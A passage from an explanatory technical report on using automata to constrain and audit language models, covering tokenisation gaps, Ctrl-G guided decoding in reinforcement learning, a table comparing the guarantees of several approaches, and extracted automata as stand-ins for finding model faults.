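The automaton also reads tokens, and a tokeniser may split a word in several ways. If a constraint requires a word but the automaton recognises only one split, the system loses some valid texts. If a constraint forbids a word but the automaton misses one split, the model can still write the word. An auditor must check that the automaton covers every split.

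*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G during reinforcement learning, both for text-only models and for models that process text and images. It trains the HMM once, on the initial model, and reuses it for every constraint. As training changes the model, the HMM matches it less well, but the guided training texts still satisfy their constraints. If the trained model later runs without the automaton, its outputs are not guaranteed to satisfy them.

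### What each approach guarantees

| Approach | What is guaranteed | What is lost or missing | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe's transducers | Any rule that passes the search, on every input | Some tagging accuracy | HMM with 74 tags |
| Somani's circuit | Four properties on 1,280 prompts | Slightly higher perplexity; no proof for the whole model | Size of GPT-2 small |
| Jiang and colleagues' programs | Agreement with a reference program on every string | Any proven link to a trained transformer | None converted |
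| BlockCert | Repeatable measurements on the tested prompts | Any simplification | 1.1 billion parameters in full, three blocks of a 3-billion model |
| Ctrl-G | The constraint, on every finished text | Some control over wording; extra computation | 7 billion parameters |

Replacing the model with an automaton gives the broadest guarantee, but only works for small models. Ctrl-G works on a much larger model because it doesn't require proving anything about the model itself. An auditor can check whether the combined system obeys some other rule by testing whether every text the constraint automaton accepts satisfies that rule. If some texts do not, whether the system obeys the rule depends on the language model.

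### When only a stand-in is practical

An outside auditor usually cannot replace or rebuild a model, and a constraint is useful only once somebody knows what behaviour to forbid. An automaton extracted from the model can help identify that behaviour. The one extracted for email addresses, for example, matched its network poorly but still helped find three of the network's real faults.

A stand-in can also show that several faults belong to one pattern. In the multiples-of-three example, the two-state automaton predicts that a network which wrongly accepts 101 will also accept 10001, 1000001 and so on. Tests can confirm only finitely many of these errors, but a separate automaton running beside the network can reject all such strings.
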